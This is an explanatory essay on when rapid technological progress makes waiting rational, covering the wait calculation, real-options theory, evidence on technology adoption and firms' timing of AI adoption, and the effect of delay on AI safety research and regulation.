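# When rapid AI progress makes waiting rational, and what that does to safety investment

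## What is being delayed, and why could faster progress justify it?

A wait calculation compares starting a project now with starting it later using faster tools. When tools improve slowly, whoever starts first finishes first. But when they improve quickly, someone who starts later may finish earlier and with less work. Artificial intelligence (AI) now improves fast enough for this comparison to matter in ordinary planning, such as when a firm decides whether to install an AI system this year or next, or a government decides when to pass a law on AI. The right choice depends on what they would be delaying and who loses out in the meantime.

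The name comes from a paper on space travel. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, asked when a crew should leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away. At 150 kilometres per second, roughly ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe, the trip takes 12,000 years, and a crew that left today would probably find the place already settled by people who set out centuries later in a faster ship. Kennedy observes, in a passage reproduced on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, that if the available speed doubled every hundred years, a crew could wait 690 years, cross in 100 and arrive after 790. Waiting longer shortens the crossing further, but past a certain date it adds more years at home than it saves in flight. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's figures for the earliest arrival, which are to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145.

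Seven years earlier, the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues had made the same calculation for computers in a half-joking note, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's machine should start at once. If it would take 41 months, researchers who wait a year and then buy a new computer will finish about three months ahead of a colleague who started immediately.

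Ethan Mollick, who helped build Wharton Interactive's business-teaching games, applied the idea to AI in January 2024 in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, on One Useful Thing. He drew on two of his own projects. The first was a game, made with the board game designer Justin Gary, that led teams through the steps of innovation. Teams often came up with a dozen good ideas in an hour of play. While the two were discussing a better version, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Mollick found that he could get a few dozen ideas from it in a couple of minutes with a set of written instructions. The second project was a set of software toolkits that his team had spent years building for teaching games. A prompt could now do much of the toolkits' work. Mollick suggests that anyone planning a project of many months ask how long it will take, how much better AI will be by then, and how much time the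 better AI would save. He also suggests asking whether, before the project ends, AI will simply do the job or change the point of doing it.

### The arithmetic of a start date

Take a project that needs three years of work with today's tools, and let tools double in speed every year. Assume for now that the team must keep whatever tools it has on the day it starts, as a starship keeps its engine. Write W for the three years, s for the length of the wait and g for the growth rate of tool speed, which for a yearly doubling is ln 2, or about 0.69. The project then ends at

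s + W·exp(−gs).

Each day of waiting delays the start by a day but also shortens the work that follows. At first, a day's wait saves about two days of work. The saving falls as the wait goes on, and the best time to start is when waiting another day would save exactly one day of work. That happens at s = ln(gW)/g, about 1.06 years from now. The work then takes 1.44 years, so the project ends after 2.5 years instead of 3.

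The 1.44 years is 1/g, whatever the size of the project. A larger project should wait longer, but once started it still takes 1.44 years. A project that would already take less than 1.44 years should start now. The 26 months of Gottbrath and colleagues and the 145 years of Kennedy's voyage are also 1/g, at slower rates of growth.

Waiting thirteen months gains the team only half a year, and that gain depends on a forecast. If tools stop improving on the day the team decides to wait, and the team keeps to its plan anyway, it finishes after 4.06 years. It has risked losing 1.06 years to gain half a year, which is worthwhile only if it puts the chance of continued progress above about two in three. A sensible team would instead monitor progress and start as soon as it saw a stall. Economists call the benefit of that flexibility the option value of waiting, which is what a decision-maker gains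 by keeping the choice open until more is known or the technology is better. Option value matters most where starting involves a large sunk cost, meaning money or effort that nobody can recover once spent, and economists have adapted formulas from finance to estimate it.

Forecasting g for AI is hard even for specialists. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of the software tasks that a model completes about half the time, measured in hours of expert human work. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that this length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. Progress has since sped up for at least one leading developer.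 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's improvement on well-defined tasks is roughly twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times around that estimate, and notes METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. None of these figures is g for a particular project, because a model that can handle longer tasks does not speed up every kind of work equally.

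### Projects that can change tools midway

Unlike starship travellers, who cannot fit a new engine once they have left, most AI projects can switch to each new model as it comes out. A reader commenting on Mollick's essay made this point, adding that a project under way brings a curated dataset, tailored tests and an understanding of the problem to the new model.

On that assumption, the team in the example starts today and its speed doubles every year while it works. By time T it has done (exp(gT) − 1)/g units of work, where one unit is a year of work at today's speed. Setting this equal to W gives T = ln(1 + gW)/g, or about 1.62 years, compared with 2.5 years for the best-timed wait with fixed tools. No wait can improve on 1.62 years, because any work done in the meantime, however slow, is work the team need not do later.

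Waiting can still save effort. A team that starts a year from now works for 1.03 years instead of 1.62, saving seven months of labour, but it finishes after 2.03 years, five months later than a team that starts today. That may be an excellent trade for a novelist or a software department, but it is a bad one for anybody who needs the result by a certain date.

Most projects lie between the starship and the freely upgraded team, and a modest ability to upgrade removes most of the case for waiting in order to finish sooner. A system's upgrade capture, c, is the share of later improvements it can use once installed, without paying the sunk cost again. The tools of a running project then speed up at the rate cg, and waiting brings the finish forward only for projects longer than 1/(g(1 − c)). With no capture, this threshold is the 1.44 years found above. With half, it is 2.9 years, and the best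 wait for the three-year project shrinks from thirteen months to about three weeks. With full capture, waiting never brings the finish forward.

AI developers face this problem because a training run, the long computation that produces a model, commits them to the hardware and methods available when it starts. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) concluded that runs of more than 14 to 15 months would lose to runs that began later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI, the research group that published the report, has since lowered the limit to about nine months. It estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together, which makes 1/g 8.6 months. But Epoch AI also thinks that developers can, with some engineering, add newly bought chips to a run in progress, so it no longer counts growing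 budgets as much of a reason to cut a run short.

The custom software in Mollick's examples had low upgrade capture, so his remark that the teams could have waited seems fair about the software. But what the teams learned about teaching through games carried over almost entirely to the new tools. Mollick himself says he could not have got an AI to help him make a game without his years of building them. He calls this danger of waiting a learning trap. It considerably weakens his examples as arguments for waiting, because a team that had waited would have had the better model but less idea what to ask it to do.

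### The incentive trap

Kennedy's "incentive trap" is a different danger. As long as travellers expect progress to continue, each generation has a reason to leave the voyage to the next, and a civilisation may put off exploration indefinitely. Kennedy's answer is that there is a best date to depart. A crew that leaves on or after that date will not be overtaken, and waiting past it only means arriving later. Kennedy also thought it irrational to wait for a breakthrough beyond the known rate of growth, because inventions are part of that growth and seldom change its overall rate.

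Kennedy's calculation assumes that ships get faster whether or not anybody flies one, but the improvement that justifies waiting may depend on someone not waiting. A reader of Centauri Dreams saw this problem from experience with computers. In 1982 this reader had run a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and a $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours. Waiting would have made sense, but only because other people were buying computers in the meantime. If every customer had waited, the sales that funded faster machines would have collapsed and those machines would not have been built.

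How much this matters depends on who waits. A single firm that postpones an AI purchase has no visible effect on the rate of progress, so it can take g as given. If most firms postponed, revenue would fall, and g would fall with it. Developers who wait lower g directly. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues against a pause in AI development because fast progress depends on investment momentum that will be hard to restart once lost. Progress does need investment, but the claim that investors would stay away after a pause is a guess, and AI's value to its users gives investors some reason to come back.

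Safety work faces a similar trap. A laboratory may plan to leave a hard safety problem to a future model, but the methods for directing that model and checking its answers come from earlier safety research. Each laboratory would also prefer to free ride, which means benefiting from research that others pay for without contributing to it.

### Five decisions

The plain wait calculation assumes that the same party waits, bears the losses from waiting and gets the benefits. Adopting AI comes fairly close to this. (Adoption means a user taking up AI, while deployment means a developer putting a model into use.) A company that holds off keeps its money, avoids a system that next year's products may outclass and learns from other companies' mistakes. It gives up what the system would have earned in the meantime and the practice its staff would have gained. Suppliers lose sales and customers may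 get worse service, but most of the loss falls on the company itself, so its own interest is a tolerable guide to whether it should wait.

When a laboratory delays safety research, other people bear the risk. The laboratory saves researchers' time, perhaps a great deal of it if a stronger model can later do in a week what now takes a team a year. But people are exposed to models that come into use before the research is done, and they have no part in the decision. Their risk depends on the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 2 per cent over a two-year delay. Kennedy's calculation has no such term, since the travellers run no special risk by staying at home. It also has no deadline, whereas the progress that speeds up safety research also brings forward the date when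 it is needed. Suppose the three-year project above is a method for detecting deception in a model that will arrive in 1.8 years. A team that starts now and upgrades as it goes will be ready in time, while a team that waits a year will save seven months of labour but finish late.

Safety infrastructure and standards include testing facilities, systems for reporting incidents and agreed technical rules. A builder who waits avoids designing them for models that will soon be obsolete. But users and the public go without them during the lead time, the interval between deciding to build something and having it working. Many companies share the benefit of what is built, so each can gain from delay as long as another pays.

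When regulators wait, they learn more about what they are regulating, and companies avoid rules that fit badly. Meanwhile, only older laws protect the public and careful developers, who must compete with rivals that spend less on safety.

Delaying the development or deployment of frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, postpones a source of the hazard rather than a protection against it. Everyone exposed to the risk gains, and safety researchers get more time. The developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead, and people whom a better model would have helped, such as patients, must wait for it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up. He rejects a pause, partly because of the benefits forgone and partly because authoritarian states might build the technology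 first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead over China allows. He therefore wants a pause as soon as possible and an international agreement.

Amodei's plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model for its own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) modeled the effect on AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has committed to would postpone it by 37 days. The effect is small because the developer continues its research during the wait with its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

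## How much is the option to wait worth?

A buyer may have reason to delay a purchase because the technology is expected to become cheaper or better, or because its value is uncertain. Expected improvement justifies waiting even if the buyer knows every future price. Uncertainty can justify waiting even when good and bad news are equally likely, because a buyer who waits can decide not to buy if the news is bad. The usual advice to buy as soon as value exceeds cost is wrong in both cases.

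### Waiting for a lower price

Suppose a machine costs c, and c falls at a constant rate g. The machine's benefits start on the day of purchase and have a present value of v. The buyer discounts the future at an annual rate r, so money a year from now is worth roughly a fraction r less than money today.

Buying now gains v − c. Waiting a little longer postpones that gain, which costs interest on it at the rate r(v − c), but the price meanwhile falls at the rate gc. The buyer should hold out as long as the fall in price is larger than the lost interest, and buy when they are equal:

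r(v − c) = gc, which means c = rv/(r + g).

Calculus gives the same answer. If today's price is c₀, a purchase at time t is worth exp(−rt)·(v − c₀·exp(−gt)) today. This value peaks when the price has fallen to rv/(r + g).

Suppose the discount rate is 10 per cent and the price falls at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, which takes about 39 per cent off over a full year. The buyer should then wait until the machine costs one-sixth of what it is worth. If the machine is worth $60,000 and costs $30,000 today, buying now gains $30,000. A buyer who waits 2.2 years pays $10,000 and gains $50,000, which is worth about $40,000 today.

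In yearly terms, the rule is to buy when a year's benefits just cover a year's interest and depreciation. If the $60,000 machine lasts indefinitely, its benefits come to $6,000 a year. At a price of $10,000, owning it for a year also costs $6,000, made up of $1,000 in interest and $5,000 in lost resale value.

Faster improvement always lowers the price at which the buyer should buy, but it does not always lengthen the wait, because the price also falls faster. If the price of the $30,000 machine falls at only 10 per cent a year, the buyer should buy it today. At 50 per cent, the buyer should wait 2.2 years. At 100 per cent, the buyer should wait until the price reaches about $5,500, which takes 1.7 years.

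The decision is harder when a technology improves at a constant price than when its price falls. If the value of buying grows at a rate α, the cost stays fixed and the discount rate is r, the buyer should wait until the value is r/(r − α) times the cost. At 5 per cent growth and a 10 per cent discount rate, that is twice the cost. But once growth reaches the discount rate, the buyer waits forever. This cannot happen with a falling price, since a buyer can never save more than the price itself. In practice, nothing outgrows the discount rate indefinitely, so the buyer waits until growth slows, which requires some idea of when that will be.

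### Waiting for news

Uncertainty is a reason to wait even when conditions aren't expected to improve. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800, takes no time to build and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there.

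At a discount rate of 10 per cent the factory is worth $1,100, so building it now gains $300. A firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price has risen, gains $850 half the time and nothing the other half. Waiting is therefore worth $386 today, $86 more than building now, even though the expected price never changes. The firm loses the first widget, worth $100, but saves $73 by postponing the $800 and another $114, on average, by not building a factory that would be worth only $550 after a fall in price.

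The firm in this example is indifferent to risk, and hedging would not change its decision. Pindyck shows that selling widgets in advance on a futures market leaves the gain from building now at $300. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642, so here the factory's value has to be more than about 1.7 times its cost.

The general version of this result comes from *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1986. Dixit and Pindyck based their 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, on the same approach. McDonald and Siegel open with a plan for a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the park, but the government can reverse a decision to wait at any time. Building therefore makes sense only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, and the model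 gives the size of that margin.

In the simplest case the cost, I, is fixed. The value of the project, V, drifts upward at an average rate α while random shocks push it up and down. The volatility, σ, measures the size of these shocks as the standard deviation of V's yearly percentage change. The investor always knows V and can wait indefinitely, so the best plan is to pick a trigger value, V*, and invest the first time V reaches it. A higher trigger brings a larger profit, V* − I, but V takes longer to reach it and may never do so.

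McDonald and Siegel work out what that delay costs. A dollar payable on the uncertain day when V first reaches V* is worth (V/V*)^β today, where β is the solution greater than one of the equation

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − r = 0,

which is

β = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²].

Raising the trigger by 1 per cent therefore lowers the present value of each dollar of profit by about β per cent. The investor wants the trigger that makes (V* − I)·(V/V*)^β as large as possible, and setting the derivative to zero gives

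V* = I·β/(β − 1).

With a discount rate of 10 per cent, an upward drift of 2.5 per cent and no volatility, β is 4 and the investor waits until value is 1.33 times cost, purely because the value is growing. If volatility is 20 per cent, β falls to 2.1 and the multiple rises to 1.9. At 40 per cent volatility, the multiple is 2.9. It rises because greater volatility makes good outcomes better and bad ones worse, and an investor who has not committed can avoid the bad ones by not investing.

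McDonald and Siegel also solve the case where both value and cost vary. The trigger is then a ratio of value to cost, and with no volatility their formula reduces to the falling-price rule above. The table applies both versions at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Volatility in the last column refers to the volatility of the ratio.

| Volatility | Ratio of value to cost needed when value grows 2.5% a year and cost is fixed | Ratio needed when cost falls at 50% a year and value has no trend |
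|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| 40% | 2.9 | 6.9 |

Volatility of 40 per cent more than doubles the required ratio for the slowly growing project, but adds only about 15 per cent to it when the price is falling fast. When a technology is getting cheaper about this fast, most of the reason to wait is the expected improvement. However, the formula treats the rate of improvement as known, which isn't true for AI.

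These margins are large even for ordinary projects. McDonald and Siegel find that if the discount rate is 2 per cent and volatility is about 14 per cent, which is less than the American stock market's, investors should wait until a project whose value has no trend is worth twice its cost. If a project is expected to lose a quarter of its value within a year, it can still be worth waiting until its value exceeds its cost by as much as 20 per cent.

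Pindyck uses the model to explain what oil companies did in the mid-1980s. Oil prices fell, and the companies became less sure where prices would go next. They paid more than ever for offshore leases, which gave them the right to drill, but spent less on developing them. Greater uncertainty had made the right to invest more valuable, but it had also given the companies more reason to wait before using it.

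The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact ratios. If the price of a traded asset moves with the project's value, as the oil price does with an oil field's, analysts can estimate the discount rate from financial markets. A new product unlike anything on sale may have no such asset, and Pindyck points out that no theory then determines the correct rate. For a new kind of AI system, both r and σ are largely matters of judgement.

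### Do firms really wait for better technology?

The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, was available from 1949, but the first large American producer didn't adopt it until 1964. The furnace accounted for 12.2 per cent of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80 per cent by 1980. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of research on such delays, reports one suggestion that steel firms were waiting for the furnace to become good enough.

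The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that this kind of waiting is common. In his essay, reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), he argued that a firm's behaviour may look irrational to someone who assumes that technology will stand still, but make sense given the improvements the firm expects. In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, David concluded that a government policy that speeds up innovation among equipment makers can slow the spread of equipment already on sale, because customers expect new equipment to become obsolete sooner.

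Rosenberg's argument was informal, and economists have since built models of it. *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) models a firm that expects a series of improvements whose timing it cannot control. The firm buys the best technology available once its own equipment has fallen behind by more than a certain amount. If enough time passes without an advance, the firm revises its expectations and may buy a technology it had earlier turned down, even though neither the technology nor its price has changed. Hoppe notes that in this model news of a discovery can also make a firm put off buying what is already available.

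Balcer and Lippman also claimed that the faster a firm expects technology to change, the further it should let itself fall behind before buying. Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in their proof and gave a numerical example in which the claim is false. A threshold still exists, but even in a model built to study waiting, expecting faster progress does not always make a firm more reluctant to buy.

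*Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption* (Farzin, Huisman and Kort, 1998) treats both the arrival date and the size of each improvement as uncertain. A firm that can switch technology only once should wait longer than the ordinary comparison of value and cost implies, because buying now means it can't buy something better later. Hoppe reports later work by Ulrich Doraszelski showing that some of this extra delay remains when the firm can switch more than once, but only a limited number of times.

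Buying early can also make later purchases more valuable. *Investment in technological innovations* (Grenadier and Weiss, 1997) models a firm that, by adopting today's version, learns how to benefit more from the next one. The model yields four strategies: buying every version, buying the first and keeping it, skipping one version and buying the next (leapfrogging), or waiting for the new version to appear and then buying the old one. The best choice depends partly on how much the firm would learn, so buying early can be sensible even when the firm is fairly sure that something better is coming.

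Evidence on whether firms behave like this is thinner than the theory. The most direct test is *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (1994) by Allen Weiss, who later worked on the model with Grenadier. Weiss studied makers of printed circuit boards who were deciding whether to adopt surface-mount technology, which attaches components directly to the face of a board instead of through drilled holes. Weiss first modelled a firm that can pay for information about how large the next improvement will be. The larger the improvement it expects, the more readily the firm suspends its decision on the current version.

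Weiss then tested the model with a multinomial logit, a statistical method for explaining choices among more than two alternatives. The results supported Rosenberg. Uncertainty about technological progress made firms less likely to adopt the version on sale. Firms with more skill and knowledge were also less inclined to adopt early. This fits the theory, because a firm that is good at gathering information gains more by waiting for it. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that late adopters simply fail to understand the technology.

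The study covers one technology in one industry, and it addresses whether firms waited, not whether they waited for the right length of time. Hoppe describes a similar finding for computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, where expectations played a significant part in when firms adopted them. In the American electricity industry, smaller companies were slower to take up new technology, possibly because they had less output to spread its cost over. Some delays that look like deliberate waiting may therefore be due to firms' small size.

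### When waiting loses its value

The case for waiting out uncertainty depends on the cost being sunk. If Pindyck's firm could return its factory for the full $800 after a fall in the widget price, building immediately would be worth $414, more than the $386 from waiting. But if the firm could get back less than $740, it should still wait.

When prices are falling, a good second-hand market does not remove the reason to wait, because a buyer who resells a machine gets only its current market price and loses the difference. To avoid that loss, the buyer would need a refund of the original price, or a short rental at a rate that did not include the machine's depreciation.

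Both rules also assume that the buyer will learn more, or pay less, without doing anything. McDonald and Siegel's investor watches V change at no cost. But in one group of models that Hoppe surveys, a firm has to pay for each new piece of evidence about a technology. It may reasonably stop paying after a few discouraging results and permanently reject a technology that would have been profitable. In another model, the first firm to adopt reveals to all the others whether the technology works, so each firm would rather let another adopt first, and there is some chance that none ever does.

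Other knowledge comes only from use, which creates Mollick's learning trap. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can gain such knowledge about AI from a small trial, without committing to full adoption.

A rival can remove the benefit of waiting. Pindyck's example is a market with room for only one firm, where a firm that delays may lose the market to a rival. Competition does not always push firms to enter early, since a second entrant can sometimes copy the first or bring out a better product. In either case, a firm cannot decide when to enter from its own costs and benefits alone.

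The opportunity may also disappear for other reasons, such as the expiry of a patent or a drilling lease. McDonald and Siegel show that if an opportunity can vanish suddenly, with the same probability every year, the investor should add that probability to the discount rate. A 20 per cent yearly rate of loss lowers the factor of 2.9 in the table to about 1.8. At the same rate of loss, the buyer of the $60,000 machine in the falling-price example should stop waiting when the price reaches $22,500 instead of $10,000. If the choice is now or never, the ordinary rule is right, and Pindyck's firm should build its factory for a gain of $300. Both rules also assume that a project starts operating as soon as the investor pays for it, which is a poor approximation for anything that takes years to build.

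In 2004, Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal raised the more practical objection that many things managers call options have no exercise date, meaning no point at which somebody has to go ahead or give up. In Tewari's summary of their position, a real option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on what the holder can lose and a meaningful decision still to come. McDonald and Siegel's option never expires, but its owner checks V constantly and invests on the day it reaches V*. A company that has only agreed to "keep an eye on" a technology may have nobody who checks and no agreed level at which to invest.

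In the widget factory example, waiting is worth $386 only if the firm checks the price next year and builds if it has risen. Any chance that the firm never returns to the question reduces the $386 in proportion, so the firm must be more than 78 per cent sure of returning before waiting beats the $300 from building now. Trials have a similar weakness. A firm that begins a cheap experiment without deciding when to end it can keep paying for years and lose more than the experiment was meant to cost.

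## Should a firm adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait?

A pilot is worth its cost only if it leaves the firm better placed for the decision that follows. Tewari formalizes this in a two-date model in which a firm can adopt AI now, pay for a pilot or wait.

At the first date, the best AI on the market has quality m₀, a single number combining capability, price and reliability. At the second date, its quality is M. The firm knows the average value of M, μ, but not M itself. In each period, AI of quality m earns the firm k·m, where k is the firm's own capability: usable data, ways of checking output, and staff who know which tasks to give the AI. Better models raise m for every customer, but k rises only with the firm's own experience. Installing a full system has a sunk cost of I, and δ is the discount factor for earnings at the second date.

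A firm that adopts now pays I and starts earning. Running the system also raises its capability by d, the learning from production. At the second date its system works as if the AI in it had quality m₀ + ρ(M − m₀), where ρ is upgrade capture, from 0 (none of the improvement) to 1 (all of it). A pilot costs p and earns nothing, but it raises capability by ℓ, the learning from the pilot. The firm then sees M and installs the full system only if that pays. A firm that waits has the same choice at the second date, having spent nothing and learned nothing. With E for the average over possible values of M, the three choices are worth:

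Adopt: k·m₀ − I + δ(k + d)[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]

Pilot: −p + δ·E[max((k + ℓ)M − I, 0)]

Wait: δ·E[max(kM − I, 0)]

As with Pindyck's factory, more uncertainty around the same average raises the value of keeping the choice open, by waiting or running a pilot, but doesn't change the value of adopting now.

### When faster progress favours waiting

Suppose the firm now expects the second-date frontier to be slightly better than it had thought. If it has already adopted, it gets a share ρ of the extra improvement, multiplied by its capability k + d. If it has waited, it gets all of the improvement, multiplied by k, but only if it goes on to adopt. Let q be the probability that it does. Faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to adopting when

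q·k > ρ(k + d).

When ρ is close to zero, any fair chance of adopting later is enough to meet the condition, but when ρ = 1 it can never hold. The same inequality determines whether faster progress favours a pilot over adopting now, except that k + ℓ replaces k on the left and q becomes the probability that a firm with pilot experience adopts. Tewari calls the result the AI waiting paradox: the prospect of better AI makes AI worth more to the firm but makes adopting today's version less attractive relative to the alternatives. The value of adopting now still rises whenever ρ is above zero, but more slowly than the value of the alternatives.

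The worked example sets m₀ = 1, k = 0.8, I = 2, d = 0.2, ℓ = 0.4, p = 0.12 and δ = 0.95. If the expected frontier is 1.8 and ρ is 0.2, adopting is worth −0.098, a pilot 0.117 and waiting 0.014, so the firm should run the pilot. If ρ is 0.8, adopting is worth 0.358 and the firm should adopt. Tewari chose these illustrative numbers to show that each option can be the best one, and they are not estimates of what a real firm would earn. The table adds values calculated from the same formulas.

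| Expected frontier | Wait | Pilot | Adopt, ρ = 0.2 | Adopt, ρ = 0.8 | Upgrade capture above which adopting is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.000 | −0.103 | −0.174 | 0.054 | 0.66 |
| 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.117 | −0.098 | 0.358 | 0.48 |
| 2.4 | 0.160 | 0.726 | 0.016 | 0.814 | 0.73 |

At 1.8 and ρ = 0.2, the condition for waiting fails. A firm that has only waited has about a 5 per cent chance of finding adoption profitable later, so the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.2. A pilot raises that chance to 57 per cent and the left side to 0.69. Faster progress here favours a pilot over full adoption, but it does not justify waiting.

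The last column of the table falls and then rises as progress gets faster. Moderate progress raises the value of having a system that can absorb it, while very fast progress adds even more to the value of reaching the second date with experience but no commitment. Tewari presents this pattern as a feature of the example and doesn't claim that it holds in general.

### How far to trust the example

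The pilot's advantage depends heavily on the assumption that a firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from running the real system (ℓ = 0.4 against d = 0.2). Tewari concedes elsewhere that a firm may learn more from full adoption. If both values are 0.4, adopting at ρ = 0.2 is worth 0.122, narrowly more than the pilot. If both are 0.2, the pilot is worth −0.045 and the firm should wait. So the advice in the paper's title, to pilot early and commit late, holds only if firms learn an unusual amount from a pilot.

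A firm can use a pilot to find out whether it may lawfully use its own data, which cases need human judgement, how to measure the quality of the output, and whether staff change their habits when they get the tool. Those answers remain useful after the model changes. Almost nothing carries over from a polished demonstration built around one model's interface, so its ℓ is close to zero however much it cost.

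The model's two-date structure makes delay less attractive, since a firm that installs at the second date pays the full cost for a single period of use. The absence of rivals has the opposite effect. Tewari allows for competition only by subtracting a fixed cost of delay from the pilot and from waiting. At 1.8 and ρ = 0.2, a cost above 0.215, or about a tenth of the price of installation, makes immediate adoption the least bad choice. But a fixed cost can't represent rivals who react to one another.

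Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software. According to the paper's disclosure, Tewari may hold investments whose value the subject could affect. A finding that firms should buy pilots instead of doing nothing suits such an investor. Readers can check the algebra, so the conflict of interest matters most for the choice of numbers.

### Do firms hold back because of AI uncertainty?

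*Awaiting the Prompt?*, a 2026 working paper by Gandhi, Kedia, Lu, Pan and Wei, is the most directly relevant study. According to Tewari's summary, firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and the paper attributes this to uncertainty about AI and the option to wait.

Four of its five authors also worked on *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which compared American firms whose workforces were more and less exposed to AI from 2021 to 2024, two years on either side of ChatGPT's release. After the release, the premium that firms paid over government bonds to borrow rose by nearly 0.08 of a percentage point more for each standard deviation of exposure. Yet the more exposed firms' shares returned about 0.55 percentage points more a month. The paper's explanation is that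 AI gave these firms an option to reorganise their work, at an unknown cost and with unknown chances of success. This widens the range of possible outcomes, which benefits shareholders but leaves lenders bearing mostly the bad ones.

That is good evidence of uncertainty but weaker evidence of waiting. Gandhi and colleagues mention that a companion paper with the same design found that exposed firms cut their net borrowing. Firms that are postponing projects would borrow less, but so would firms facing more expensive credit. The price of insurance against default rose clearly for one- and three-year terms and less clearly for longer ones, a hint that investors expect the uncertainty to be resolved within a few years.

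Total investment can fall without firms delaying AI adoption. A firm that no longer knows how many office staff it will need might postpone a new building but still buy AI.

Other research links AI to more investment. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measured a firm's exposure to AI by how closely its share price moves with the use of AI on OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to hundreds of models. Capital spending grew about 9 per cent faster at firms with one standard deviation more exposure to AI in general. Exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps using other software, had no significant link to investment after controlling for general exposure. However, the share-price measure may well pick out companies that sell AI or its equipment, which had every reason to expand. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial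 Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) attributes all the growth in capital and research spending among listed American companies to the largest ones that speak well of AI. Total investment could therefore grow quickly even if most firms are hesitating.

Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, built an index of AI uncertainty from newspapers and found that a rise in the index does not bring the broad changes in employment and output that follow ordinary uncertainty. If firms were hesitating severely, such changes ought to appear.

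Surveys of AI use show little sign that firms are postponing plans to adopt it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from about 117,000 American businesses, roughly a tenth of those the Census Bureau approached. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 per cent of firms used AI in some business function, and these firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. About 22 per cent expected to be using it within six months.

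Firms have recently adopted AI at about the rate they planned. At the start of 2025 about 9 per cent planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June the actual rate was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026). At the end of 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent did in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. In 2023, by contrast, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. Some may have decided to wait, but ordinary over-optimism would produce the same gap.

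These comparisons don't distinguish firms that are deliberately waiting from firms that have no use for AI, because both are counted among the nearly four-fifths that expect not to use it in the next six months. The rise since early 2025 also looks steeper than it was, because the Census Bureau widened its question that November from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function.

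Those who do use AI now use far more of it. Borri and colleagues count the tokens, or fragments of text, that models process through OpenRouter. The monthly total rose from 21 trillion in September 2025 to 483 trillion a year later. OpenRouter handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI use, so some of that growth may come from customers switching to it from other services.

### Is subscription AI too easy to cancel to be worth waiting for?

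Exposed firms could be cutting investment while others rush to adopt AI if adopting it requires almost no commitment. A firm that pays by the month or by the token can stop at any time. It also gets new models as they appear, so its upgrade capture is high.

In Tewari's example, with the expected frontier at 1.8 and ρ at 0.2, cutting the sunk cost from 2 to 0.2 makes adopting worth 1.70, compared with 1.18 for waiting. The pilot is worth slightly more, at 1.74, but adopting is worth more than the pilot once ρ exceeds 0.25. Most subscriptions should have a ρ well above that.

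If this explains the figures, firms should be quicker to adopt uses they can drop than uses that require rebuilding something, and broadly they are. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 per cent of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers use it in 23 per cent of firms, sometimes without the firm having formally adopted it. Distribution, production and sourcing, where AI has to fit in with machinery and suppliers, are among the functions where it is used least. Europe looks similar. A study reported in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) found that AI was widely used across the euro area but deep integration was still limited.

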